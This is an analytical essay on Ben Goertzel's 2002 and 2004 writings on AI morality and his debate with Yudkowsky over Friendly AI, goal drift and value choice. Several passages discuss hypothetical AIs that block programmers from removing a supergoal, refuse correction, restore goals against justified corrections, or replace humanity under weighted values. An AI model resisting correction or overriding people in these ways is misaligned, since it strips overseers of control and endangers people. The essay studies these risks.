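# Ben Goertzel's Early Essays on AI Morality: "Thoughts on AI Morality" (2002) and "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (2004)

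## The two essays and the Friendly AI theory they answer

"Thoughts on AI Morality" (May 2002) and "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (17 February 2004) are essays by the American artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel about the values of machines more intelligent than people. He published both in *Dynamical Psychology*, an online journal he ran at irregular intervals from the mid-1990s to 2015. In the earlier essay, Goertzel (2002) argued that an AI which keeps rewriting itself is more likely to keep broad, abstract values than a specific one such as "be good to humans". He concluded that its builders should put the abstract values at the top and teach it that kindness to humans follows from them. In the later essay, Goertzel (2004) saw two strong options for the future. The first, which he called "AI Buddha", was to build an AI on a principle he named Voluntary Joyous Growth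 (maximize happiness, growth and choice) and let it become vastly superintelligent. The second, "AI Big Brother", was to build an AI dictator with stability as a main goal, which would keep the peace and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred AI Buddha.

The 2002 essay is largely a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 theory of "Friendly AI" addressed how to build a machine that is benevolent to humans and stays so by its own choice. The 2004 essay extends the dispute to wider questions about what a good future would be.

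### A builder and his correspondent

Goertzel was trying to build the kind of AI his essays discuss. His résumé from about 2002 lists a doctorate in mathematics, eight years as a professor in departments of mathematics, computer science and psychology, and then Webmind, a company he founded in 1997. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described its purpose as "creating and commercializing the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He and his co-founders planned to support themselves by using pieces of the unfinished system to predict financial markets. Private investors put in roughly $21 million, but Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. He then took a research post at the University of New Mexico and began work with former colleagues on a new design, Novamente. His CV of May 2021 lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC from 2001 to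 2011, so he was running that project when he wrote both essays.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Goertzel argued in person and on SL4, Yudkowsky's email discussion list for futurists. Goertzel traced many of the ideas in the 2002 essay to exchanges on the list between 2000 and 2002, and to conversations with Yudkowsky and with Peter Voss, another AI developer.

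Goertzel and Yudkowsky at first disagreed about how quickly an AI's intelligence would rise. In October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI whose intelligence would rise slowly, within an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or failing that, that one should design for it anyway. By May 2002, Goertzel was at least calling a rapid rise plausible.

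Goertzel and Yudkowsky were colleagues who read each other's drafts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) carried a blurb from Goertzel that praised it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Goertzel signed the blurb as chief technology officer of Webmind, which had closed two months before the work's launch on 15 June. Yudkowsky (2002) had already read the Novamente manuscript when he replied to "Thoughts on AI Morality" on 6 May, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*.

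### Takeoff, Singularity and Transcension

Goertzel thought the programs of 2002 raised no serious moral questions of their own, because people operated them and were to blame for what the programs did. He expected that to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to think and learn across domains at or above the human level, whether or not it works like a human mind. An AGI would act on its own and could also modify itself. In these essays, "self-modification" means an AI rewriting its own code or design, mainly to become more intelligent. This matters because a more intelligent program is a better programmer, so each round of rewriting may make the next one more effective.

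The extreme case is a hard takeoff, in which an AGI at roughly human level works on its own code and its intelligence grows exponentially. An AGI that begins this process is called a "seed AI". Goertzel granted that nobody could estimate the exponent and that some unforeseen limit might stop the growth, but he thought the subject was urgent as long as a hard takeoff was plausible. He used the term for estimates ranging from minutes to years, while Yudkowsky used it only for weeks or hours and called months or years a slow takeoff.

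Yudkowsky thought the fast version was the most likely, but he argued for planning for it even if it wasn't. A forecaster being conservative about a toll bridge's revenue assumes half as many cars as expected, while an engineer being conservative about its design assumes ten times as many, most of them fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, he argued, an AI that stays Friendly with powerful nanotechnology at its disposal would probably stay Friendly in charge of city traffic, but the reverse might not be true.

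A hard takeoff is one route to the Singularity, the point at which technology changes too fast for an individual human mind to follow even in outline. In 2002 Goertzel read the trend curves as placing it around 2040 to 2060. The second essay uses a broader concept, "Transcension", a word he borrowed from a novel by Damien Broderick. A Transcension is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology at any speed, so linear or even logarithmic progress could eventually produce one. A Singularity is one kind of Transcension, and Goertzel thought it extremely likely that the change would come that way. The speed affects how urgent the issue is, since people alive today would have little reason to worry about a Transcension ten thousand years away.

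Goertzel used the idea of an attractor to consider whether anyone can steer a Transcension. An attractor is a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is the attractor. The inside of the bowl is its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead there. If there are two bowls side by side, where the marble ends up depends on where it starts. A system that reaches a strict mathematical attractor stays there forever, but Goertzel also allowed "probabilistic" attractors, which are only very likely to persist, or which change slightly over time. He later treated some ethical principles as attractors in this looser sense.

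Goertzel saw several ways a Transcension might go. There may be many possible end states, with present choices determining which one is reached. Mind and reality may settle into the same end state whatever people do. Or humans may enter a domain that other minds already occupy, and how they arrive will make no significant difference to it. He had no idea how to assign odds to these possibilities. If the outcome is fixed, the only ethical decision left is whether to pursue a Transcension at all, so everything he said about choosing good values for an AI assumes that the outcome is still open.

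### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky built his theory on the distinction between supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which are desirable only so far as the AI predicts that they lead to a supergoal. A commuter, for example, opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to make money. For the chess program Deep Blue, winning was the supergoal, and pieces and strategic positions mattered only as means to it. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, outcome A has a desirability of 14.81 and event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a change elsewhere cuts A's desirability to 10.06, E's drops to 8.35 without anyone having to edit it.

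A Friendly AI, in this scheme, has Friendliness as its only top-level supergoal, which roughly means benefiting humans and not harming them. All its other goals are means to that. It improves itself because a more capable future AI, if Friendly, will do more good. Yudkowsky stressed that the AI has no motive to pursue an aim that does not lead to Friendliness, so Friendliness has no rival goals to overrule. He warned programmers against making self-improvement a second supergoal as a shortcut. He assumed a model of Friendliness content based on volition, under which the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. But he regarded content as a very small part of the design.

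It is hard to keep such an AI Friendly once it can rewrite anything in itself. Yudkowsky did not trust fixed prohibitions like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories to do this. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he wrote; a mature one would sooner or later notice and drop any rule that its own goals gave it no reason to keep. Goertzel agreed. Yudkowsky proposed instead that the AI judge a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by the results it predicts. An AI that wants Friendly outcomes would predict that unFriendly goals would lead it to unFriendly acts, so, judging by its current goals, it would not adopt them. He expected a self-improving AI to restore deleted features that support Friendliness, just as it would eventually reinvent a deleted fast sorting algorithm because it has a use for it.

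As it stands, this argument protects whatever supergoal the AI happens to have, mistakes included. Yudkowsky saw the difficulty. Suppose that an AI is certain of three supergoals and its programmers try to remove the third. If it stops them, its future self will pursue all three; if it lets them, its future self will pursue only two. The AI judges these outcomes by its current supergoals, so it stops them. His remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", is to leave the AI uncertain about its supergoals. The AI treats what the programmers enter as a correctable hypothesis about what Friendliness is, not as its definition, and takes their later remarks as evidence.

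The arithmetic is Bayes's theorem, which Yudkowsky first applied to an ordinary belief, that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI begins by giving this a 10% chance. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, there are 9,000 in which curiosity leads to discoveries and the programmer says so, and only 9 in which it doesn't and the programmer mistakenly says it does. Once the programmer has said it, the AI must be in one of those 9,009 worlds, so the probability rises from 10% to 99.9%. The same reasoning applies to the belief "this act is Friendly", so the AI can learn about its own supergoal from its teachers. It also has a reason to let them change its goals, since the correction will probably bring it closer to what it was aiming at.

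Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first version starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer and refuses correction, because a revised goal would mean fewer copies. A much later version reads the instruction the same way but asks before acting, because it has worked out that a ten-second delay does little harm if it is right, while obliterating the Midwest does great harm if it is wrong. Yudkowsky did not think that uncertainty would be enough. If the so-called probabilities are only strengths that certain signals raise or lower, the AI will end up pursuing the signals. So he added machinery that let the AI examine the reasoning behind what its programmers told it, and correct that reasoning too.

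Goertzel's 2002 summary of the theory is short, and he admitted that it could not do justice to the original. He described a single supergoal, which he glossed as "Be good to humans", and the subgoals under it. People would teach the AI what Friendliness is, keeping it off the internet until it understood, and a Friendly AI would modify itself in Friendly directions. He left out the treatment of supergoals as hypotheses. This omission matters because his main objection was that Yudkowsky had put a concrete value at the top of the hierarchy, where Goertzel's own model of the mind called for abstract ones. Yudkowsky's supergoal was closer to an open question that the AI would keep investigating. Goertzel's 2004 description came nearer to this, since he mentioned the "shaper network", Yudkowsky's term for the causes inside an AI that help to produce its supergoals.

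### The two questions of 2002

Goertzel organized "Thoughts on AI Morality" around two questions: which moral systems are likely to survive over time among AGIs, and how people can create AGIs that will probably act in accordance with a moral system they consider desirable. The answer to the first question constrains the second, because there is little point in giving an AI values that it will discard when it rewrites itself.

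Goertzel made the questions more definite by naming some general values of his own and asking how a builder could instill them in an AGI and how likely the AGI would be to keep them. He also wanted AGIs to value humans. He did not want an Earth full of machines that feel about humans as most humans feel about sheep, let alone bacteria "or instances of Microsoft Word". But he was unsure why a mind as far above humans as humans are above sheep should value humans in particular, especially if it could create equally complex creatures with little effort.

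The engineering question also depends on where the AGI comes from. A digital copy of a human brain would start out with human values, including aggression and selfishness. An AGI evolved from simulated organisms might also be selfish, although Goertzel saw no reason why a breeder could not reward compassion instead. He focused on deliberately designed AGI, partly because he was designing one and partly because he expected this route to succeed soonest.

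In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 list in June 2002 that he had meant *Creating Friendly AI* to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" He argued that a few programmers act on behalf of all humanity and that what they build may last forever, so they should not fix their own morals in it. He wanted the AI to be able to work back from what its first teachers told it to something that does not depend on them. Goertzel, by contrast, was relaxed about relying on his own values. He acknowledged that people he respected held other values, and wrote that by a "positive" force in the universe he meant one in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system.

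Goertzel claimed little certainty for his answers. He called them "speculations and intuitions" and expected experiments on moderately intelligent AGIs, still below the human level, to give a better practical sense of the matter. He guessed that a Friendly goal system was extremely likely to go wrong under self-modification, and he understood Yudkowsky to think this fairly unlikely. He said that no existing science or mathematics could settle the question. In 2004 he again called for research on primitive AIs before anyone chose between his two options.

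Goertzel had made the same point on SL4, in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: supergoal stability* on 3 May 2002. Goertzel wrote that people used to offer rough arguments about the stability of weather systems, until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only once there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment with. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He replied that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as random drift is not looking at the forces that make it more than drift, and so will not be able to build a Friendly AI.

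## Whether abstract values survive self-modification

Goertzel began his case for abstract values by distinguishing basic values, which are general and sit near the top of a value system, from derived values, which are the specific rules that follow from them. His main example of a basic value was "value human life", which he thought all human cultures share. People derive rules from it, such as "Thou shalt not kill" and "Abortion is wrong", but disagree about those rules. When he wrote, most Americans accepted capital punishment, while in many other countries people thought it barbaric. He took the strong feelings on both sides as a sign of how deeply people hold the shared value.

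Derived values can also change quickly. Americans in 2002 had roughly the same biology as Americans 150 years earlier, but they condemned a wife's adultery much less severely. Goertzel concluded that nobody should expect an AGI, which doesn't even share that biology, to arrive at the moral rules of modern Western culture on its own.

Which values are basic depends on the kind of mind. For humans, "value human life" is basic, and "value life" is a largely separate and much weaker value. For an AGI that starts from "value life", "value human life" might be just one derived rule, with about the same status as "value cows" has for humans.

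### Why Goertzel expected a Friendliness goal to be overturned

The dual network is Goertzel's model of how a mind is organized, which he had developed in books since 1993. It joins a hierarchy of concepts to a web of associations between them. Concepts become more abstract towards the top of the hierarchy, and control follows the same order. The part of a mind that deals with animals in general, for instance, would have a good deal of control over the parts that deal with dogs and horses. A value system is one region of this network, with the basic values near its top. The argument against Yudkowsky then runs as follows:

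1. Complex minds tend towards the dual-network form, which is an attractor for complex systems in general.
2. In a dual network, abstract elements sit at the top and control the more concrete ones below.
3. Friendliness, or "be good to humans", is a concrete value, and Yudkowsky put it at the top, with more general values below it as means.
4. So a Friendly AI's values start out in a form that its mind will tend to abandon, and repeated rewriting will overturn them.

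Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's design came close to guaranteeing "a total upheaval of the value hierarchy". He also objected to the content of the goal, which he thought would be unnatural to any radically nonhuman mind. But he acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis, and that his confidence in it came from piecing together hints from several disciplines.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 May 2002 that the argument confuses the ordering of categories, from specific to general (rocking chair, chair, furniture), with the ordering of goals, from means to ends. An end need not be more general than the means to it. Deep Blue's supergoal, for example, was to win, which the rules of chess define exactly. Controlling the centre of the board is a means to winning, but it is a much looser and more abstract idea.

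Yudkowsky thought that goals mostly sit at a middle level of abstraction, in what psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair" is a standard example. It is about the most abstract category that people can still picture, and they use much the same movements with every chair. He thought much of Friendliness could sit at this level, at first for humans and later for the AI. Even if Friendliness turned out to be highly abstract, he thought it would not be very hard to keep stable, so long as the AI kept getting feedback and its abstract categories stayed tied to concrete ones. A programmer pressing a yes/no button would be enough feedback.

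Yudkowsky's reply is good, though "confuses" is a little unfair. Goertzel was claiming, as part of his model, that control and abstraction line up, which Yudkowsky denied. But he gave little support for this claim beyond saying that the structure occurs throughout mind and nature. Deep Blue shows that a working goal system can be arranged differently, although it was not a general intelligence and could not rewrite itself.

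The premise that Friendliness is concrete is also doubtful. In one passage Goertzel classed Friendliness with values such as making living things happy, but in another he ranked "be good to humans" below them as a narrower rule. A supergoal that the AI keeps correcting, like Yudkowsky's, is hard to place on a scale from concrete to abstract.

Even if the premises hold, an upheaval might move Friendliness down the hierarchy without removing it. Goertzel's own plan puts kindness to humans in that lower position, as a derived value. But his human example suggests that this position gives it little protection. Societies that all value human life still disagree about whether to execute prisoners. An AGI could keep "value life" through every rewrite and still change its views about people, much as Americans changed theirs about adultery.

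Human history is also weaker evidence than it seems that abstractness helps values survive. Basic values may have outlasted particular cultures because the same biology keeps producing them. Goertzel traced "value and protect children", for example, to the need of all mammals to care for their young. A self-modifying AI could rewrite whatever part of its design serves the same function.

### Abstract principles as attractors

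In the 2004 essay, Goertzel reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He distinguished abstract principles, the ethical systems that apply them in a particular society, and the specific rules those systems generate. He described modern American ethics as a network of compromises that would look quite different in a couple of hundred years, with or without a Transcension. Rules such as "Be nice to humans" or "Obey your human masters" belong to networks of that kind, so he did not expect them to survive a Transcension.

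Goertzel thought humaneness, Yudkowsky's word for what humans at their best wish they were, was broad but too messy to last, because it is a mix of human intuitions rather than a clear general principle. He expected the principles most likely to survive to be those that resemble patterns found in many kinds of complex system. In the 2004 version, he therefore looks for values that are simple and widespread in nature as well as abstract.

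A value can be simple and abstract without being good. Goertzel thought that a lust for power, if someone programmed it in, would probably survive self-modification too, because it has both properties.

Goertzel had been more conciliatory two weeks before the essay. In the SL4 post *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) called the Friendly AI ethic "a reasonably good one" and argued that a stable AI would need such a specific ethic as well as an abstract principle and some skill at comparing ethical systems. This is easier to defend than the claim that specific values are unlikely to last, because the AI would use the principle to guide revisions and the specific ethic to decide how to act in the meantime.

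Goertzel had used the idea of attractors against Friendliness before he wrote either essay. In emails to Yudkowsky dated 28 January 2001, which he posted on his weblog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel 2001), he guessed that AIs would drift towards indifference to humans. He expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, just as most people find other people more interesting than computers or animals. The AIs would not want to kill anyone, but Friendliness might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

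He also expected natural selection to play a part, because computing resources are finite and AIs can copy themselves. Yudkowsky objected that evolution requires imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or allow its copies to be less Friendly. Goertzel answered that imperfect copying is a good way to learn. An AI that can't predict the effects of a change to its code could make a clone with the change and see what happens.

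Goertzel's experiments with genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions through mutation and selection, had convinced him that a population ends up in a large basin of attraction almost regardless of where it starts. If indifference to humans has a larger basin than warmth towards them, indifference will eventually dominate. He agreed that the first self-copying AIs would probably want Friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still be true 99 generations later.

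The argument assumes a population under selection, in which Friendliness is one weighted goal among many. Yudkowsky's design had Friendliness as the only supergoal, and he saw no reason for such an AI to let competition develop. Also, if starting values hardly matter, giving an AI joy or growth as its top value is as futile as giving it Friendliness, unless joy and growth have large basins of attraction. Goertzel suspected in 2004 that they do, but he had not measured any value's basin.

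### Errors that accumulate and errors that get corrected

In *Novamente goal system*, a draft section of his team's book posted to SL4 in March 2002, Goertzel (2002) argued that even a single AI might drift away from Friendliness by rewriting itself. Novamente could imitate Yudkowsky's design, he wrote, by keeping a goal called MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and treating other goals as subgoals of it. He imagined the AI making a small mistake while modifying itself to stay Friendly, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. That slightly wrong notion would then guide its next modification, which could make the notion worse still. He thought some such mistake was almost inevitable, but he did not know whether the mistakes would add up.

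The chance that a value survives repeated self-modification depends heavily on the risk of losing it at each rewrite. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each rewrite independently has a 0.99 probability of keeping the value. The value then survives 100 rewrites with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the probability per rewrite is 0.9999, the value has about a 0.99 probability of surviving 100 rewrites, but only about 0.37 of surviving 10,000. With any constant risk, however small, the AI will eventually lose the value if it keeps rewriting itself. But the value can survive indefinitely if the risk shrinks fast enough as the AI improves. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at every rewrite, the value has about a 98% chance of never being lost.

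Yudkowsky's position was closer to the shrinking-risk case. In 2000 he called zero errors an improbable goal but thought that zero nonrecoverable errors should be achievable, because programmers can correct the AI while it is stupid and the AI can recognize errors itself once it is smart. His May 2002 objection to the idea of random drift rests on this reasoning. A mind that is trying to stay Friendly has a reason to look for the kind of mistakes considered in the calculation above, so they aren't independent accidents.

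Yudkowsky was more worried about the opposite problem, that an AI would protect a mistaken supergoal. In February 2002 he wrote that, without extra design work, an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable". That December he argued to Bill Hibbard, who wanted AIs to learn to value human happiness, that a simple learning system would remove any part of itself that could alter its top-level goals. Hibbard remarked that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection.

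The two worries are compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing changes that an AI considers and rejects, while Goertzel was describing side effects that it fails to notice. Yudkowsky later allowed for both in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he thought that an AI's values might drift while it was improving itself haphazardly, and later freeze.

An AI that checks its idea of Friendliness only against that same idea won't detect a mistake in it, however intelligent the AI becomes. It needs independent evidence of what its makers meant. Yudkowsky's treatment of the supergoal as a correctable hypothesis would provide this, as long as the AI keeps the evidence and continues to interpret it properly. So his reply works for an AI that has his whole design, but rather less well for self-improving minds in general.

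### Whether a value can keep its name and lose its meaning

In the March 2002 draft, Goertzel considered preventing drift by giving the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially, but he thought this would be very hard to do. Each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others, so a major rewrite can change what Friendliness means even if the part of the program that represents it always looks the same. He doubted that even a superhuman Novamente could keep the full meaning constant.

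This is a serious problem for Goertzel's own proposal. "Joy" and "growth" also get their meanings from other concepts, and they have fewer definite cases to fix those meanings than "don't kill humans" does. Goertzel even expected the meanings to shift. In the 2004 essay, he wrote that joy, growth and choice would start out grounded in human feelings and gain "other, related groundings" during the Transcension. If these are only loosely related, an AI might come to count as joy some internal state that no human would recognize as joy, and still describe itself as maximizing joy. Abstract values may seem durable partly because a broad word fits many different outcomes.

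In the draft, Goertzel suggested continual contact with Friendly humans as a remedy. People who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions of their concepts, and he hoped, but was not certain, that an AI living among people would do the same. Like Yudkowsky's yes/no button, this remedy relies on something outside the AI to keep a value's meaning stable, and it could work for specific values as well as abstract ones.

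Abstractness may also be a proxy for how much of the mind depends on a value. In *Summary* (1999), Yudkowsky advised designers to justify an AI's goals and spread them through its whole knowledge base, because an arbitrary goal falls apart when damaged, but "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." Goertzel relied on a similar idea in 2002 when he guessed that an AI would probably undo an artificial link between its pleasure and its concept of human happiness, but would be more likely to keep values thoroughly integrated with the way it works. Philip Sutton, a reader of that essay, suggested in *I've just read Ben's article* that values wired in early might shape an AI's development in ways that persist after the AI deletes the values.

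Integration explains some cases that abstractness doesn't. Hibbard suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain to stop loving her children. She would refuse, even though her love is for particular people rather than for something abstract.

In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) analyzed goal drift mathematically and considered, among other things, which concrete goals might best survive repeated self-modification. He cautioned that he had proved nothing and that it was still unclear how serious goal drift would be. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed goals about goals, which would steer a system back when self-modification led it away from its intended aims.

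In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel went further and wrote that a mind really has a goal only if it would regrow the goal after losing the explicit statement of it. A person's honesty, for example, is spread through habits, memories and relationships, so deleting one statement of it would not remove it. He also wrote that for drift to stay within limits, repair must undo more drift between rounds of changes than the next round will add.

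Suppose each round pushes a system one unit away from its goal, and repair then removes a fifth of the accumulated distance. The distance never exceeds five units, whereas 100 pushes in the same direction without repair would move the system 100 units. Repair can therefore limit the compounding errors discussed in 2002 even if the value isn't abstract. But the repair process must aim at the right thing, and a reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that such a system might treat a justified correction as damage and restore the old goal. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 2002 about goals that are too stable.

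### Experiments on present-day systems

Goertzel had hoped since 2002 to test these ideas on moderately intelligent AIs, and the 2026 essay describes how he would begin. Researchers would copy an AI agent into an isolated environment, delete the statement of one of its goals, erase supporting memories or cut the links between the goal and its actions, and measure whether the goal returned and how quickly. Goertzel thought his own agents were ready for this, but he had not yet run the experiments. As described, they would measure how well a value recovers from damage. To test the claim in the early essays, someone would have to give comparable agents an abstract principle and a specific rule, integrate both equally well, and see which lasted longer.

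Developers already retrain language models after their first training, so they can test whether broad principles or specific rules hold up better under further training. Goertzel, however, was writing about systems that modify themselves. In retraining, the developers choose the new examples and the objective, and the model does not decide whether to accept the change in light of its current goals. If a principle survived this outside pressure, that would be some evidence that it is robust, but little evidence of what a system would keep when redesigning itself. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about that choice and its unnoticed side effects.

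## Joy, growth and choice as guiding principles

Even if abstract values last longer under self-modification, a builder still has to decide which ones to start with. In the 2004 essay, Goertzel looked for a principle general enough to apply beyond human society but definite enough to rule something out. He started with happiness and added another value each time the principle allowed a future he didn't want.

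### From happiness to Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel started from Cosmic Hedonism, his name for the view that the best future is the one with the most happiness. Happiness has no settled definition, but he thought finding one could be part of the goal. He was more worried about what he called the problem of the "universal orgasm", that the happiest possible universe might be a single wave of bliss in which thought, life and humanity had disappeared.

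So Goertzel added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss doesn't count as growth because nothing new appears in it. But the definition doesn't require the new patterns to be in anybody's mind. A universe with a mindless mass of bliss in one galaxy and machines building ever more intricate crystals in the next would do well on both joy and growth.

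Goertzel didn't expect the human race to last long under the combined principle, Joyous Growth, either. He wrote that people are so far from maximal happiness that they are "basically begging to be transcended". An AI following the principle could use the same matter and energy for happier and more complex minds.

Goertzel's third value was choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation. Combined with joy and growth, it gives Voluntary Joyous Growth.

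Goertzel found some support for this combination in a proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the SL4 list. Smigrodzki's rule for ethics was "Find rules that will be accepted", modelled on Karl Popper's advice to scientists to look for conjectures with more empirical content than the previous ones. Goertzel argued that this rule leads to nearly the same three values. Only minds with wills can accept a rule, so such minds must exist, and they will tend to accept rules that make them happy. They may also accept bad rules out of ignorance or self-delusion, so they need to keep growing in knowledge and self-awareness. This version places growth inside minds, which would exclude the crystals. Goertzel noted the difference but kept his wider definition.

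### How far choice protects humans

No single future is likely to maximize joy, growth and choice, so someone following the principle has to weight the three. Goertzel said so, but he gave no weights. In a hypothetical example, an AI compares a future in which humans stay with one in which it replaces them, and scores each out of ten for joy, growth and choice. The weights can determine which future comes out ahead, and therefore whether humans survive.

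| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6.00 | 6.75 |
| Humans replaced | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 5.50 |

With equal weights, the AI replaces humanity. If choice gets half the weight and the other two principles get a quarter each, the AI leaves humans alone. With these scores, the outcome changes when choice has about 39% of the weight. Two builders could therefore both adopt Voluntary Joyous Growth and still disagree about whether to preserve the human race.

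The low score for choice in the second future also depends on counting the overruling of existing people as a serious loss. If the AI instead adds up all the choosing in the universe, a trillion free new minds could more than make up for the eight billion people it overruled, in which case even a heavy weight on choice would favour replacement.

When wills conflict, Goertzel's rule is that the AI should side with the being whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. But suppose that humans want to keep the Earth and a superintelligence wants to use the planet's matter to make happier minds. Under this rule, humans would keep the Earth only if that produced more joy and growth than the AI's plan, and Goertzel had already granted that humans do poorly on joy. So the rule removes most of the protection that choice was supposed to add.

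Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel wrote that human choices would still be "respected and figured into the equation" even if AIs found a better use for the matter and energy that humans take up. But other terms in an equation can outweigh a person's refusal, and an AI that went ahead for that reason would not be respecting it. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could go on living as they do now after a Transcension. He thought the ethical course was to admit this and try to persuade them that the rewards were worth the risk.

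Goertzel also considered putting choice first. Under "Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism", minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth matter only when choices conflict. He objected that every mind in the universe might choose to live alone in a simulated video-game world. Their choices would never conflict, so the other two values would never apply, and the minds could forever stay unhappy and refuse to grow.

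This objection is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's reason for adding choice, which was that beings should be free to choose unhappiness or stagnation. The players harm nobody else, so to count their future against the choice-first version, he has to let joy and growth sometimes override a choice that affects only the chooser. The choice-first version wouldn't have saved humans in a dispute over the Earth either, because it resolves conflicts in the same way. At the end of the essay, he admitted that he was strongly inclined towards the choice-first version, and also towards Joyous Growth with no protection for choice.

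### Compassion and the preservation of what exists

Goertzel nearly made compassion a fourth principle, since he regarded it as in a sense the root of all ethics. He left it out because he thought it followed from the other three. Beings that want more joy and growth will usually be good to others, because this encourages the others to contribute. Without the principle of choice, an AI could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, whereas an AI that values choice has a reason to help the existing minds improve.

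Goertzel supported this with a story about evolution. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, so being kind benefits a member even when the others aren't relatives. He thought this would produce only moderate compassion, well short of Mother Teresa's. He found it harder to see how compassion could evolve in a society as large as modern America, but he suspected that a society without it would break up into tribes, where it would evolve again.

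Both arguments work best among rough equals who need each other. A tribesman gains from keeping his neighbours healthy, but a vastly superior AI may gain nothing from keeping humans healthy. Its compassion would then rest on the value it gives to choice, which brings back the problem of the missing weights.

Philip Sutton, who had also commented on the 2002 essay, pointed out that a draft had omitted the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel named this value "Nostalgia" and replied that he had left it out because it wasn't very important to him. He was attached to his family, pinon pines and Jimi Hendrix CDs, and he wanted people to be able to keep such things if they chose, but he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past.

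Goertzel thought growth and Nostalgia would conflict only in a "full" universe, where all matter and energy was part of something that somebody wanted to keep. He would choose growth in that case, but he doubted that the universe would ever be full. This is too optimistic about the early stages, because a new superintelligence could use the Earth's resources long before it could reach other stars. It might want to use the things people care about while most of the universe was still empty.

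### Humaneness and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The main alternative Goertzel considered to his own principle was Yudkowsky's idea of humaneness. Yudkowsky had told him that an earlier draft misdescribed Friendly AI, so Goertzel instead criticized a theory he called "Humane AI". He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have answers to his objections. In Humane AI, an ethical system is good to the extent that people, after careful thought and discussion, would on average consider it good.

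Goertzel objected that different ways of combining people's wishes may give different results, and somebody has to choose among them. He also objected that the majority can be wrong. Most people believe in God and think it good that they do, so belief in God would count as humane. He considered this belief ethically undesirable and felt responsible for keeping it out of any AGI. He conceded that this might look "bizarrely egomaniacal", but replied that most people had once accepted slavery. Asking instead what wiser humans would want requires a standard of wisdom that doesn't come from what humans are or wish they were.

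Three months later, Yudkowsky (2004) offered a more detailed proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He described humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. An AI would predict what people would wish for under these conditions and act where their wishes agreed.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by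 it.

This largely answers Goertzel's objection about God. The AI works out what people would want if they had correct information, so a wish that depends on a false belief should be discarded without the programmers having to decide which religious beliefs are true. Yudkowsky also wanted the process to run far enough ahead to discover which modern practices people would come to condemn as they now condemn slavery.

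Yudkowsky had a partial answer to the problem of defining wisdom. Asking how you would define it if you were wiser is circular, but an AI can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that improved version of you for a better definition, and so on. The standard therefore starts with the person. Someone still has to decide how far the process should go and what counts as an improvement, and Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choice of starting point could have a huge effect on the future.

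Goertzel's point that different methods give different results still holds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that several starting definitions might each lead to a different stable answer, and said he could accept this if the answer was a good one. He also acknowledged that people's wishes might not cohere at all, in which case the AI should report failure rather than force a result.

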